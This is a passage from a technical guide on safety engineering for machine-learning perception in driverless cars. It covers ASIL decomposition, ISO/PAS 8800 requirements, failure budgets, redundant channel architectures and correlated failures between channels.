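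All three splits depend on *sufficient independence*. Sari and Reuss explain that if the elements are not independent enough, both requirements revert to the original level. Suppose a designer builds the second channel from conventional image-processing software but connects it to the detector's camera. A dirty lens can blind both channels, so both must meet the original level D. Sari and Reuss propose extending dependent failure analysis beyond faults to include the technological shortcomings of sensors and algorithms.

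### What an ASIL leaves unmeasured

An ASIL grades only how rigorously a part must be guarded against faults, so it does not limit how often a fault-free network misses a pedestrian. Part 9 of ISO 26262, which covers decomposition, and the draft of Part 8 both exclude nominal performance. NHTSA's lane-keeping study also excluded perception failures not caused by malfunctioning electronics.

ISO 26262 sets numerical targets for random hardware failures. For ASIL D, the usual target is less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. These targets cover only hardware failures, so designers need a separate figure for misses by the machine-learning component.

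### A failure budget for the city car

Suppose the city car's developer accepts at most one dangerous miss in 10 million hours of driving. A dangerous miss means that the car fails to brake in time for a pedestrian it could have avoided. Suppose also that each car must brake for a pedestrian once every 10 hours of driving. Both figures are invented, and a real developer would have to justify its own figures with data from the streets where its cars drive.

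In 10 million hours a car would have one million such encounters, so the budget allows one miss per million encounters. The same calculation in rates is:

allowed misses per encounter = (1 miss / 10,000,000 hours) ÷ (1 encounter / 10 hours) = 1 / 1,000,000

A detector that misses one pedestrian in 10,000 exceeds this budget a hundredfold. In a fleet of 2,000 cars, each driving 5,000 hours a year, the detector alone would produce 100 dangerous misses a year, while the budget allows one. The radar channel must therefore catch at least 99 of every 100 pedestrians the detector misses, which is where the guideline's one-in-100 limit comes from. Failures in hardware that meets the ASIL D target would add at most another tenth of the budget, so the developer must either set aside that share or tighten the limit on misses.

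The result depends on the encounter rate. If the car worked near schools and had to brake for someone every hour, the same budget would allow only one miss in 10 million encounters. With the same detector, the radar channel could miss only one in 1,000 of the people the detector missed. A developer who moves the service to busier streets has to redo this calculation even if nothing in the car changes.

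### From the budget to requirements on a network

A machine-learning team still can't build to a requirement like "miss no more than one pedestrian in 10,000." ISO/PAS 8800 covers the step of turning it into requirements the team can build to. The engineers responsible for the whole vehicle do the hazard analysis, and the specification applies once they have given the AI system a safety requirement. The system may get one because it performs the function itself or because it serves as a safety mechanism for something else.

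Clause 9 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers deriving requirements for the AI system, and clause 10 covers choosing the technology, architecture and development measures to meet them. In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (2025), written for the British Standards Institution (BSI), Richard Hawkins of the University of York applies both clauses to a component that detects road signs. Hawkins explains that each refined requirement must trace back either to something outside the AI system, such as an allocated safety requirement or a critical scenario, or to a possible cause of a functional insufficiency. Developers must also justify why the refined requirements are reasonable.

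Hawkins's example begins much like the city car's budget. A vehicle-level analysis sets a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles, and the number of signs the car expects to pass turns this into a probability of missing any one sign. The camera sees each sign in many frames, so the system architect works out how many frames must contain a detection for the car to respond safely. Braking performance on a poor road determines how far away detection must begin. Three safety requirements (SR) result:

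- SR1: detect stop signs on the planned path, in the right place, in 95% of frames in which one is within 80 metres.
- SR2: where there is no stop sign, avoid reporting one in more than 99% of frames.
- SR3: place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

These percentages look lax compared with a budget of one in a million. At a hypothetical 30 frames a second, a component that only just met SR2 could report about 18 phantom signs a minute. The requirements make sense only because later software combines many frames before the car acts.

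Combining frames helps much less when errors occur together. If 5% of frames failed at random, the chance of ten failures in a row would be about one in 10 trillion. But a component that saw 19 signs perfectly and never saw the twentieth would also meet SR1, if SR1 is read as an average over all frames. A detector that cannot recognise someone in reflective strips would similarly miss that person in frame after frame. The city car's requirement should therefore be stated per encounter, for example: "Report a person in the car's path within 0.3 seconds of their coming into view, in all but one of 10,000 encounters."

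Hawkins next translates the three safety requirements into terms a development team can measure. Machine-learning requirement MLR1 sets a minimum *mean average precision* of 0.90. This score combines how many real signs the component finds, how many of its reports are correct, and how well the box it draws around a sign overlaps the true one. MLR2 requires the same score across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, light, obstruction and damage to the sign. Hawkins's simplified list has four settings each for rain, fog and glare, and three each for light, obstruction and damage, which makes 1,728 combinations. A further requirement is to have data on every viable combination.

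A single score is convenient but can hide the failure that matters most, because a network could make up for extra missed signs with fewer false reports. Hawkins therefore requires developers to show that the chosen threshold satisfies SR1, SR2 and SR3. For the city car, it would be safer to keep missed pedestrians as a separate requirement, so that no other improvement can offset them.

Clause 10 requires developers to justify the chosen type of AI, allocate requirements to its components, and argue that their architectural and development measures are effective together. When the AI system meets a requirement only in part of its *input space*, the range of inputs it may receive, developers must report this to the vehicle's engineers. In Hawkins's tests, the selected model kept its 0.90 score up to a haze level of 0.5. Above that level, the vehicle's engineers would have to use another safeguard,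 such as a different sensor or a rule against driving in thick fog.

### Sorting AI by its use and by the available methods

ISO/PAS 8800 draws on ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report that covers machinery and other industries as well as cars. The report sorts AI along two scales. One, the *usage level*, describes what the AI does. The examples in the right-hand column are for the city car.

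| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside a safety-related system and can make automated decisions | A detector whose reports alone decide whether the car brakes |
| A2 | Works inside a safety-related system but cannot make automated decisions | A network that diagnoses faults in the radar |
| B1 | Helps only during development, for a function that can make automated decisions | A tool that generates braking rules |
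| B2 | Helps only during development, with no automated decisions | A tool that suggests test scenes |
| C | Is not part of a safety function but can affect one indirectly | A detector backed by a radar channel that carries the whole safety goal |
| D | Cannot affect a safety function, because of segregation and control of its behaviour | A voice assistant on its own computer |

These letters are unrelated to ASILs, since usage level D is the least demanding and ASIL D is the most. The committee's example of usage level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. The city car's detector would do this under a D + QM split. At one miss per 10,000 encounters, it would need the radar channel to act about once every 100,000 hours.

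The other scale, the *technology class*, describes how far existing safety standards can be applied. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology entirely under those standards. Class II technology requires additional methods, which engineers can identify. For Class III, they know of no adequate set of methods. *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024), which adopts the same text, reproduces a table combining the two scales. At levels A1 to C, there is no known way to reduce risk sufficiently with Class III technology. At level D, any class is acceptable because segregation separates the technology from the safety function.

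One component can contain parts of different classes. Engineers can review the software libraries that run a neural network as they would any other code, so these libraries are Class I, while the trained model is more likely to be Class II or III.

TR 5469 is guidance and sets no mandatory requirements, as the testing company Nemko notes. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will set such requirements. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN, describes Part 1 as requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards. Part 2 is guidance. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* contains worked examples, and the comment period on a committee draft closed on 11 April 2026.

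### Can a learned component carry a high level?

Some engineers think a learned component can perform a safety function, given suitable methods. Salay and Czarnecki proposed new requirements, such as partial specifications and rules for collecting data, where ISO 26262's software part does not fit machine learning. TR 5469 includes an example of a mobile robot whose neural network turns camera images into a depth map, which conventional software uses to decide whether to stop the motor. The committee places the network at usage level A1 and rates it Class II, so it accepts that a learned component can be central to a safety function. However, the example is weak evidence because it lists questions developers should answer and kinds of evidence they might collect, but gives no measured failure rate.

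Others would give a learned component no safety level at all. Morikawa and Matsubara take this approach with their external monitor. For systems that are hard to test, TR 5469 likewise suggests separating the risk from the AI, which moves the AI to usage level C. Some existing standards forbid AI in safety functions outright. The best argument for giving learned components no safety level is that testing can't establish a hard upper bound on a network's error rate. It gives only a confidence interval, and even that assumes the test data resemble what the car will meet on the road.

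Under the second position, D + QM, the city car's conventional radar channel must achieve the safety goal alone, so it could miss only one pedestrian in a million. In the guideline, the radar channel has to catch only 99 in 100 of the people the detector misses, because the budget also requires the detector to find 9,999 people in every 10,000. The detector therefore carries part of the safety case, regardless of its label.

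The label would matter a lot if a software update introduced a bug that blinded the detector without raising an alarm. If the radar channel generally misses one in 100 pedestrians, each car would then have a dangerous miss every 1,000 hours, and the fleet of 2,000 would have about 27 a day. C + A and B + B don't solve this either, because they also require each channel to achieve the goal by itself.

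The developers could look for a much better conventional channel, or lower the car's speed until a simple short-range sensor is enough. If they can do neither, they should stop treating the detector as QM. The processor and the code that run the network can meet ASIL D by established methods, which would make the silent bug much less likely. The trained model needs separate evidence, under ISO/PAS 8800, that it misses no more than one pedestrian in 10,000.

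## Choosing how to arrange the redundant channels

The city car's failure budget allows one miss in a million encounters with pedestrians. Its designers hope to meet it with a camera channel and a radar channel, but they still have to choose a rule for combining the two outputs into one brake command. The choice matters because, under the wrong rule, two good channels together miss more pedestrians than either would alone.

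### Misses against false alarms

Suppose each channel misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and, in any minute with a clear road ahead, raises a false alarm with probability q. (This miss rate is invented, and is ten times the camera detector's so that all the channels can be equally good.) Suppose also, for now, that the channels' errors are independent, although real channels have some errors in common.

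If the car brakes when either of two channels reports a person, it misses someone only when both channels miss that person, which happens once in a million encounters (1/1,000 × 1/1,000). But a false alarm from either channel also stops the car, so if each channel has a false-alarm probability of q, the probability of a false stop is 2q − q², or about 2q when q is small.

If the car brakes only when both channels report a person, a miss by either channel is enough to cause a collision. The car then misses about 2 pedestrians in 1,000, twice as many as with a single channel, while the rate of false stops falls to q².

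A majority vote among three channels is wrong only when at least two of them are wrong. If each channel is wrong with probability p, the vote is wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³. The vote therefore gives about 3 misses in a million and a false-stop probability of about 3q².

The fleet of 2,000 cars has a million encounters a year, and each car drives for 300,000 minutes. If q is 1 in 1,000 (also an invented figure), the rules compare as follows.

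| Rule | Misses per encounter | False stops per minute | Fleet's misses a year | False stops per car a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1 in 1,000 | q | 1,000 | 300 |
| Brake if either of two reports a person | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 2q | 1 | 600 |
| Brake only if both report a person | about 2 in 1,000 | q² | 2,000 | 0.3 |
| Brake if two of three report a person | about 3 in 1,000,000 | about 3q² | 3 | 0.9 |

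Braking when either of two channels reports a hazard just meets the budget, but each car then makes more than one false emergency stop a day. Braking only when at least two of three channels agree reduces these to about one a year. However, the system then misses a hazard if any of three pairs of channels misses it, instead of just one pair, so each channel would have to improve to about one miss in 1,700 to meet the budget. Using two channels and requiring both to agree makes sense mainly in a car with an attentive driver, who can brake when the system does not.

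### One channel that monitors itself

The simplest arrangement is a single channel from sensors to brakes with built-in checks. A watchdog timer detects a program that has stopped responding, range checks reject impossible values, and the camera reports a loss of power. The channel checks its own fitness to drive, and if it finds a fault, the car alerts its driver or stops.

Self-monitoring checks can detect a dead camera but not a missed pedestrian, because an empty road is a plausible report. In *The Safety Shell*, Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues (2023) surveyed ways of handling functional insufficiencies and found that sanity checks, heartbeat signals and condition monitoring cannot detect a missing object. They also cite a study of automated test cars in which faults accounted for 14% of disengagements and functional insufficiencies for 69%, so self-monitoring addresses the less common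 cause.

A single-channel design is cheap to build, but its safety is hard to justify. In *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) examined how suitable established aircraft architectures are for learned components. They point out that a single channel must meet the whole safety requirement by itself, and that engineers have no broadly accepted way to determine a learned component's failure rate. They think a single channel may be acceptable where the safety requirements are minimal.

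Driver assistance can often meet that condition. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the methods behind BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks elsewhere, and contrasts it with an ordinary lane-keeping system. In the ordinary system, a violent steering movement would overpower the driver, so engineers add a limiter that caps the steering force. The limiter needs no complex perception and can meet ASIL D. The driver corrects the gentler errors that remain, which nobody would do in the city car, so one failure to keep the lane every 1,000 hours may be acceptable.

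### Hot standby

A *hot standby* is a second channel that runs all the time without controlling the car, so that it can take over at once. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) analyses one that BMW was already road-testing. The main channel runs driving strategy and vehicle control on separate computers, while the fallback channel has its own sensors and runs both on one computer. When automated driving begins, the main channel becomes "active" and the fallback channel stays "ready".

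In a primary and backup system, switching logic decides which channel drives the car. *Experiences from Large-Scale Model Checking* (2020) describes one with three fallback modes, chosen according to which computer or subsystem has failed. This arrangement needs fewer components than duplicating everything, but it depends on correct switching logic. If that logic fails, it may leave a failed channel in control or replace a healthy one. A backup that fails while on standby does no immediate harm, but the car still has to detect the failure.

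The greatest weakness of hot standby is that the backup takes over only after a failure is signalled. In the aviation version that Fenn and colleagues discuss, the main function must detect its own errors, suspend itself and alert the backup. This is harder for a learned component than for traditional software. They suggest reversing the usual assurance levels, so that the backup meets the highest level and the learned function a lower one. That makes the backup more trustworthy, but it still doesn't trigger the switch when the detector wrongly outputs an empty road with high confidence.

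Fu, Groote and colleagues (2020), in *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving*, partly address this weakness. They add a safety channel with simpler algorithms, fewer sensors and its own network, and a controller compares its outputs with the main channel's. As a last resort, an emergency channel that uses no sensors stops the car. They expect this design to cost less than three full channels but give no figures.

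### Two-out-of-three voting

When three channels vote, none has to detect its own faults, because the other two can outvote it. Werling and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified version of BMW's design. A camera, a radar and a lidar channel each track nearby objects, estimate the lane's position, and check whether the car is keeping a safe distance for its speed. A separate "comfort channel" does the ordinary driving. If it does not respond sufficiently and at least two of the three channels request emergency braking, the car brakes.

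The effect of a failed channel depends on how it fails. If it goes dead and the voter counts the missing output as a vote against braking, both remaining channels have to report the pedestrian, and misses rise from about 3 in a million to 2 in 1,000. If it sticks at "brake", a report from either of the others stops the car, so misses fall to one in a million but false stops rise to about 2q. The car therefore has to identify the failed channel and change the voting rule, or end the journey. A voter failure is worse because it can make all three channels useless, so designers have to build the voter to a very high standard.

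Voting can greatly reduce the testing needed. In one of Werling and colleagues' examples, testers record 1,000 representative encounters in which the three sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. Allowing for the small sample, the estimated miss rates are 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002, and the vote misses about 11 pedestrians in a million. Testing the whole system as a sealed box would take about 100,000 encounters without a miss to support the same figure. The hundredfold reduction depends on the sensors' misses being independent, and testers still need evidence that they are.

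Another example has a stricter target. The car must avoid a vehicle that partly blocks its lane, and may fail no more than 5 times in 10 million such situations. Demonstrating this directly would take about two million trials without a failure. If the channels vote, each could fail about 4 times in 10,000 and still meet the target (3 × 0.0004² ≈ 0.0000005), and a test programme could plausibly measure that rate.

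Fu and colleagues note that the Boeing 777's flight controls use triple redundancy, but describe it as too costly for automated driving. *Reliability of fault-tolerant system architectures for automated driving systems* (2022) found that two-out-of-four systems are considerably more reliable than two-out-of-three ones, but questioned whether the gain justifies the extra components. For sensors, moving from a two-out-of-two to a two-out-of-three arrangement changed reliability only marginally. That analysis covers faults; for missed pedestrians, the calculated improvement from the third sensor is a factor of several hundred.

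Voting may not lower the level of rigour each channel needs either. ASIL decomposition requires each channel to meet the original requirement by itself. Werling and colleagues concluded that perception errors prevented each of their channels from doing this, so every channel had to keep the original ASIL. They suggest that a revised standard could account for how redundancy limits such errors.

Voting also requires the channels to choose between two possible answers. Three channels can vote on whether to brake, but if they estimate three different positions for the lane, there may be no majority.

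### Doer/checker and its origin in Simplex

Control engineers paired capable but untrusted controllers with simple, trusted ones well before cars used neural networks. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the *Simplex architecture*, which let engineers try new control software on a running machine without endangering it. An advanced controller normally runs the machine while a simpler, thoroughly verified one stands by. Decision logic tracks the machine's state, such as its position and speed, and switches to the simpler controller if the machine is about to leave the set of states from which that controller can recover.

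The city car's simple controller would only have to brake. At v metres per second, the car needs 0.5v + v²/14 metres to stop, which is about 21 metres at 50 km/h and 9 metres at 30 km/h. The decision logic would hand control to the simple controller before the gap to the nearest obstacle fell below this distance, so nobody would have to verify the advanced controller.

The decision logic would still need a measurement of the gap to the nearest obstacle. A sensor can read the position directly on a laboratory machine, but in the city car the obstacle's position comes from perception software. If the decision logic used the camera detector's output, it would let the car hit any pedestrian the detector missed.

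A *doer/checker* arrangement keeps the decision logic and usually replaces the simple controller with a stop. The doer proposes an action, and the checker can only accept or veto it. For the city car, this means braking when either channel reports a person. If the two channels are equally good, the result is about one miss in a million and 2q false stops.

In the most basic version in Hanselaar and colleagues' survey, the checker tests the doer's plan against the doer's own *world model*, its internal picture of the road and the objects on it. Such a checker can reject a path through a pedestrian only if the doer has detected that pedestrian. A better version gives the checker a separate world model, often a simpler one that engineers can trust more. In the city car, the radar channel supplies this separate model.

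If the doer fails, the checker stops the car. If the checker fails silently, the doer drives on without protection, so the car has to monitor the checker and stop or slow down when the checker fails. A checker that raises false alarms still protects the car from its own planning errors, but stopping unnecessarily puts the car at risk of being hit from behind.

Doer/checker needs one capable channel and one simple one, which makes it cheaper than three-way voting. Fenn and colleagues describe a typical aviation allocation in which the monitor meets the highest assurance level and the complex function meets a lower one. They add that this pattern assumes losing the function matters less than letting it misbehave. That assumption is reasonable for a shuttle that can stop anywhere, but not for a car that could lose the function on a level crossing.

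They also warn that simple range checks may not be enough for a learned component, and that a more capable monitor is harder to verify. *Certified Control* takes this objection further, setting out three essential properties for a monitor and arguing that the classic design cannot have all three in an autonomous car. The argument is strongest when the checker has to understand the scene almost as well as the doer, and weaker when the checker only has to detect something solid ahead.

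### Adding a fallback

A veto rules out a plan but doesn't provide another, so *doer/checker/fallback* adds a channel that supplies one. Under the fallback plan, the car might drive slowly to a safe place or keep its lane until a driver responds.

The computer scientist Hermann Kopetz proposed an arrangement with four subsystems in 2020. The *primary* and the *fallback* both produce targets for speed and direction in every cycle, and the *monitor* checks both sets. The *decision system* forwards the primary's output if the monitor approves it, and otherwise the fallback's. Wilfried Steiner, who directs the research group TTTech Labs, explains the reasoning in TrustMotion's *E/E Architectures on the Way to Level 4*. The primary, the monitor and the fallback are each a *fault-containment unit*, meaning that designers treat the whole unit as failed if any part of it fails. They also assume that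 it may fail in the worst possible way, including by sending any sequence of messages.

Each kind of failure has a different effect:

- If the primary fails, the monitor rejects its output and the car follows the fallback.
- If the monitor fails, it may reject a good plan, and the car switches to the fallback unnecessarily. It may also approve everything, which does no harm until the primary errs.
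- If the fallback fails, the car can continue on the primary, but it has lost its reserve.
- A failed decision system could block or corrupt every command. Kopetz therefore divides it into two units and restricts how each can fail, for example with lockstep processors.

Steiner's group used *model checking*, in which a computer works through every failure scenario that a model allows, and showed that the architecture stays safe if any one unit fails. The guarantee doesn't cover the primary and the monitor both overlooking the same pedestrian, because two units are then wrong at once. Steiner's target for the whole system is at most about one failure in 100 million hours. The city car's fleet drives 10 million hours a year, so at that rate it would have about one failure every ten years, a tenth of what its budget for misses allows.

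The driver-assistance company Mobileye uses a similar scheme, *primary-guardian-fallback*, to extend voting to questions with more than two answers. *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, by Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, gives an example in which the primary and the fallback each predict where the lane is, and the guardian judges whether the primary's prediction is valid. The car uses the primary's prediction if it is valid and the fallback's otherwise.

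They state that if each system fails with probability at most ε, independently of the others, the combined error is of order ε², as in a majority vote. The result is wrong if the primary is wrong and the guardian approves it, which has probability ε². It is also wrong if the guardian rejects the primary, rightly or wrongly, and the fallback is wrong, which has probability 2ε²(1 − ε). The sum is 3ε² − 2ε³, the same as for two-out-of-three voting, so three systems that each err once in 1,000 cases together produce about 3 errors in a million.

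For a simple decision to brake or not, the two schemes are identical. Mobileye gives the example of a camera as the primary, radar as the guardian and lidar as the fallback. If the camera and radar agree, the car follows their output. If they disagree, the lidar's output has to match one of theirs, which makes a majority.

The cost depends mostly on the fallback. Mobileye's fallback is a complete self-driving system, which is expensive, but a fallback can be much simpler. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) describes a layered fallback. After rejecting a plan, the car can continue with the last acceptable plan, follow a fail-safe path prepared earlier, or make an emergency stop. In simulation, these layers and their checks prevented collisions even when one component issued unsafe commands. However, reusing an earlier plan doesn't help if that plan already failed to account for the pedestrian.

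### The Safety Shell

A simple fallback usually ends the journey, and it may not handle the complicated scene that made the main channel fail. Hanselaar and colleagues designed the Safety Shell to avoid both problems. It contains two or more different channels, each able to continue the journey alone. An *arbiter* tests every channel's plan against every channel's world model and chooses one plan, usually several times a second.

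For each plan, the arbiter estimates risk at every future moment by multiplying the probability of each bad event by its severity and adding the results. If the risk exceeds a threshold, the arbiter calculates the *last safe intervention time*, or how long the car can follow the plan before emergency braking can no longer prevent the danger. It keeps the preferred channel while that channel's plan is safe. If danger is approaching, it switches to another channel with a safe plan. It triggers emergency braking only when the danger is immediate and no other channel has a safe plan.

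When the channels first disagree, the arbiter waits before switching, because the warning may be a false alarm that soon disappears. Each alternative channel has a *consideration time*, and the arbiter switches to that channel only when the last safe intervention time has fallen to that length. In one simulated run, the main channel placed a pedestrian well away from the road, while the second channel predicted that the pedestrian would step into the road. The last safe intervention time was 1.6 seconds and the second channel's consideration time was 1.5 seconds, so the arbiter waited. A tenth of a second later the two times were equal, and the arbiter switched to the second channel.

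Designers can derive a starting value for the consideration time from how gently they want the car to brake. If v is the speed, a the comfortable deceleration and b the maximum, the consideration time is (v/2) × (1/a − 1/b). For the city car at 50 km/h, with a comfortable deceleration of 3.5 metres per second squared and a maximum of 7, this is about one second. A pedestrian who steps out 25 metres ahead leaves only 0.3 seconds to spare, so the arbiter would have no time to wait. Waiting therefore helps mainly with dangers that at least one channel detects early.

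Hanselaar and colleagues compared six designs in simulation at 29 to 90 km/h. They tested a single channel, two versions of the Safety Shell, a doer with a checker and emergency braking, a "fused" design that plans only through space that both world models mark as free, and a checker with two extra world models that can restrict the doer's commands. These are the results when one or two channels failed to detect a pedestrian or vehicle.

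| Design | Collisions, one channel affected | Reached goal, one affected | Collisions, two affected | Reached goal, two affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single channel | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Doer with checker and emergency braking | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Fused world models | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Checker with two extra world models | 0% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Safety Shell, two channels | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
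| Safety Shell, three channels | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

When only the main channel was affected, every design with a second world model avoided every collision. The sophisticated arbiter added no safety in these tests, but it let the car finish its journey. When the same pedestrian or vehicle was missing from two world models, only the designs with a third, independent world model avoided a collision.

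The Safety Shell also handled false alarms well. When the second channel reported a pedestrian who was not there, the doer with a checker braked at 8 metres per second squared and never reached its goal. With the false pedestrian in the car's lane, both versions of the Safety Shell reached the goal, and their peak braking averaged 0.2 metres per second squared.

These percentages do not predict collision rates on real roads. The researchers chose which channels would fail and gave all the world models the same capabilities, although real checkers are normally simpler. They set the risk threshold partly by their own judgement of what risk was unreasonable, and they warn against generalising from ten kinds of test. They know of no method for measuring how different two channels are. The Safety Shell needs at least two complete driving systems, which makes it the most expensive arrangement here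 unless a manufacturer already has several driving systems to combine.

### How The Autonomous compared the architectures

Manufacturers had little systematic help in choosing among these designs. Steiner's company, TTTech Auto, described trade-off studies as largely missing and desperately needed in its announcement for the talk *Enabling safe self-driving cars by using monitors*. The Autonomous, an industry network that TTTech Auto launched in 2019, founded a working group on safety and architecture in 2021 to provide such a study. The group published its first report, *Safe Automated Driving: Requirements and Architectures*, in late 2023.

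Fraunhofer's *Architectures for Safe Automated Driving* (2024) summarises how the group assessed architectures for a highway use case. The group collected them from the literature and companies' publications, described them at a similar level of detail, and assessed them on six criteria: availability, reliability, scalability, simplicity, safety of the intended functionality, and cybersecurity. The architectures fell into three broad families. *Monolithic* designs rely on one channel; *symmetric* designs give several channels the same role, as in voting; and *asymmetric* designs give them different roles, such as doing and checking.

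The most suitable designs shared the doer/checker/fallback pattern. The fallback keeps the car driving after a failure, which matters on a highway. The pattern also makes ASIL decomposition effective, because designers can concentrate the strictest requirements in the simpler parts. That benefit is smaller when the checker makes its own perception errors, as the city car's radar channel does.

The criteria were qualitative, so the result is an expert judgement, not a measurement of collisions avoided. TTTech Auto also had an interest in the outcome, because Steiner was already arguing publicly for architectures with a monitor. However, BMW's engineers arrived at a similar design for a real system, the Personal Pilot L3. Werling and colleagues report that its main channel fuses all the sensors, and that the car switches to a safe fallback path if the car's state violates safety limits computed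 from at least two individual sensors. They see a strong resemblance to both doer/checker/fallback and Mobileye's scheme. Their design also uses a vote inside the checker, so voting and checking can be combined.

The working group identified making subsystems sufficiently independent as a key difficulty in implementing any of these diagrams in hardware and software. By November 2024 it was studying how to argue for that independence, how safety and security overlap or conflict, and how to monitor vehicles after release.

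### Matching the arrangement to the vehicle

Three facts about a vehicle narrow the choice of arrangement. If a human can take over at once, the automation can disengage when something fails. If stopping is safe, the car doesn't need a channel that can keep driving after a failure. If a simple checker exists, designers can avoid building and verifying several sophisticated channels.

The city car has no driver. It can usually stop in a city street, but not on a level crossing, so it needs a fallback that can drive slowly to a safe place. A simple checker exists for its main hazard. The doer/checker/fallback arrangement therefore suits it best, with the camera channel as the doer, the radar channel as the checker and a separate 15 km/h mode as the fallback. The designers have to keep the radar's false alarms rare, since a report from either channel stops the car.

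| Can a human take over? | Is stopping at once safe? | Is there a simple checker? | Suitable arrangement | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | Yes or no | Yes | Single channel with self-monitoring and a limiter | Lane keeping with capped steering force |
| At once | Yes or no | No | Single channel with self-monitoring, or two channels that must agree if false alarms are dangerous | Emergency braking in a car with an attentive driver |
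| After several seconds | Not always | Yes or no | A checker or a vote, with a hot standby that drives until the human responds | Automated driving in motorway traffic jams |
| No | Yes | Yes | Doer/checker | A slow shuttle on a closed site |
| No | Yes | No | Two-out-of-three voting, followed by a stop | A slow shuttle among bushes and litter that a simple sensor cannot tell from people |
| No | No | Yes | Doer/checker/fallback | The city car |
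| No | No | No | Several full channels that check one another, or a narrower operational design domain | Driverless lane changes in fast, dense traffic |

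## Making redundant channels fail at different times

The miss rates for voting and the other arrangements were calculated as if the channels' errors were independent, but real channels miss some of the same things. A child half hidden behind a parked van is hard for both the city car's camera and its radar to detect, even if the two sensors are not connected. Designers therefore try to give the channels different weaknesses.

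### What a small correlation costs

Suppose two channels each miss a fraction p of pedestrians. Their *correlation*, r, is 0 if a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more likely, and 1 if they always miss the same people. The probability that both miss the same person is:

joint miss rate = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

If two independent channels each miss a pedestrian with probability p = 1 in 1,000, both miss the same pedestrian with probability p², or 1 in a million. A correlation of r = 0.01 between their misses adds about 10 in a million, so the pair misses about 11 pedestrians in a million.

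Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, apply a simplified version of this formula to cars and remark that correlations as low as 0.01 are rare in nature. Even at r = 0.01, the pair fails at most about 100 times less often than one channel, however reliable each channel is.

The city car's detector misses one pedestrian in 10,000. Suppose its radar channel misses one in 1,000 overall (an invented figure). Under the redundancy guideline, the radar may miss up to one in 100 of the people whom the detector misses. It may therefore be up to ten times as likely to miss one of those people as to miss a pedestrian in general, which corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.003 between the two channels' misses.

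Engineers who assess redundant hardware use a similar measure, the *beta factor*, which is the probability that, when one channel fails, a common cause has made the others fail too. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) cites data that put it between 0.07 and 0.4. The guideline's one in 100 is well below that range, so two similar channels would probably not meet it. Littlewood also doubts that the factor stays constant as engineers improve each channel. If they mainly remove faults that only one channel has, the proportion of shared faults rises.

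### Hard cases are hard for every channel

Two channels can fail together without sharing a part or a bug. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why for separately written programs. They imagined all the programs that different programmers might write for one task, and let θ(x) be the fraction of those programs that fail on input x. Two programs picked at random both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives:

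joint failure rate = p² + the variance of θ

The programs fail independently only if the variance is zero, which requires every input to be equally hard. For a detector, x is an encounter with a pedestrian, and θ(x) is the fraction of networks that would miss that person, out of all those a developer might have trained.

Suppose that 99% of the city car's encounters are easy, and each channel misses 1 person in 10,000. The other 1% are hard, perhaps because it is dark and raining, and each channel misses 9% of people. (These figures are also invented.) The average miss rate is still about 1 in 1,000:

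0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.09 ≈ 0.001

But the probability that both channels miss the same person is:

0.99 × 0.0001² + 0.01 × 0.09² ≈ 0.000081

The pair misses about 81 people in a million, even though the channels' misses are independent within the easy encounters and within the hard ones. About nine-tenths of each channel's misses happen in hard encounters. If one channel has missed someone, the encounter was probably hard, so the other channel has about an 8% chance of missing that person too, which gives an r of about 0.08 in the correlation formula.

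Adding more channels of the same kind helps less than it would if they failed independently. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical examples, a single program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five such programs would fail on fewer than one input in a billion. When inputs vary in difficulty as Eckhardt and Lee assumed, it takes seventeen programs to do as well. On the hardest inputs, voting can even increase the chance of failure. If 60% of networks would miss a particular pedestrian, a vote among three networks has a 65% chance of missing that person, and a vote among five has a 68% chance.

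In the model, keeping the city car out of the hard 1% of conditions would also cut the joint miss rate, from 81 in a million to one in 100 million. Narrowing the operational design domain can therefore reduce joint misses more than adding another channel. This works only for difficulties that the car can recognise in advance, such as fog, and not for those it can't predict, such as a pedestrian wearing reflective strips.

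Developers can also assign different networks to different conditions. *Mitigating potential deviations*, a guide by Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov published by the University of York, describes a trial with a radio-controlled model car. One network classified the car as being on a straight or in a corner, then passed the steering to a specialist network for that case. This arrangement did significantly better than a single network in early tests, but the classifying network sometimes selected the wrong specialist.

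### Giving the channels different hard cases

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both programs come from the same population, so that an input which is hard for one is equally hard for the other. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered programs that teams develop by deliberately different methods. Each method then has its own θ, and the joint failure rate becomes:

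joint failure rate = p₁ × p₂ + the covariance of θ₁ and θ₂

The *covariance* is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. It is negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, and the pair then does better than two independent channels.

The table applies this to the city car. Each channel still misses 9% of people in the 1% of encounters that are hard for it, and 1 in 10,000 people in the rest. Only the overlap between the two channels' hard encounters changes.

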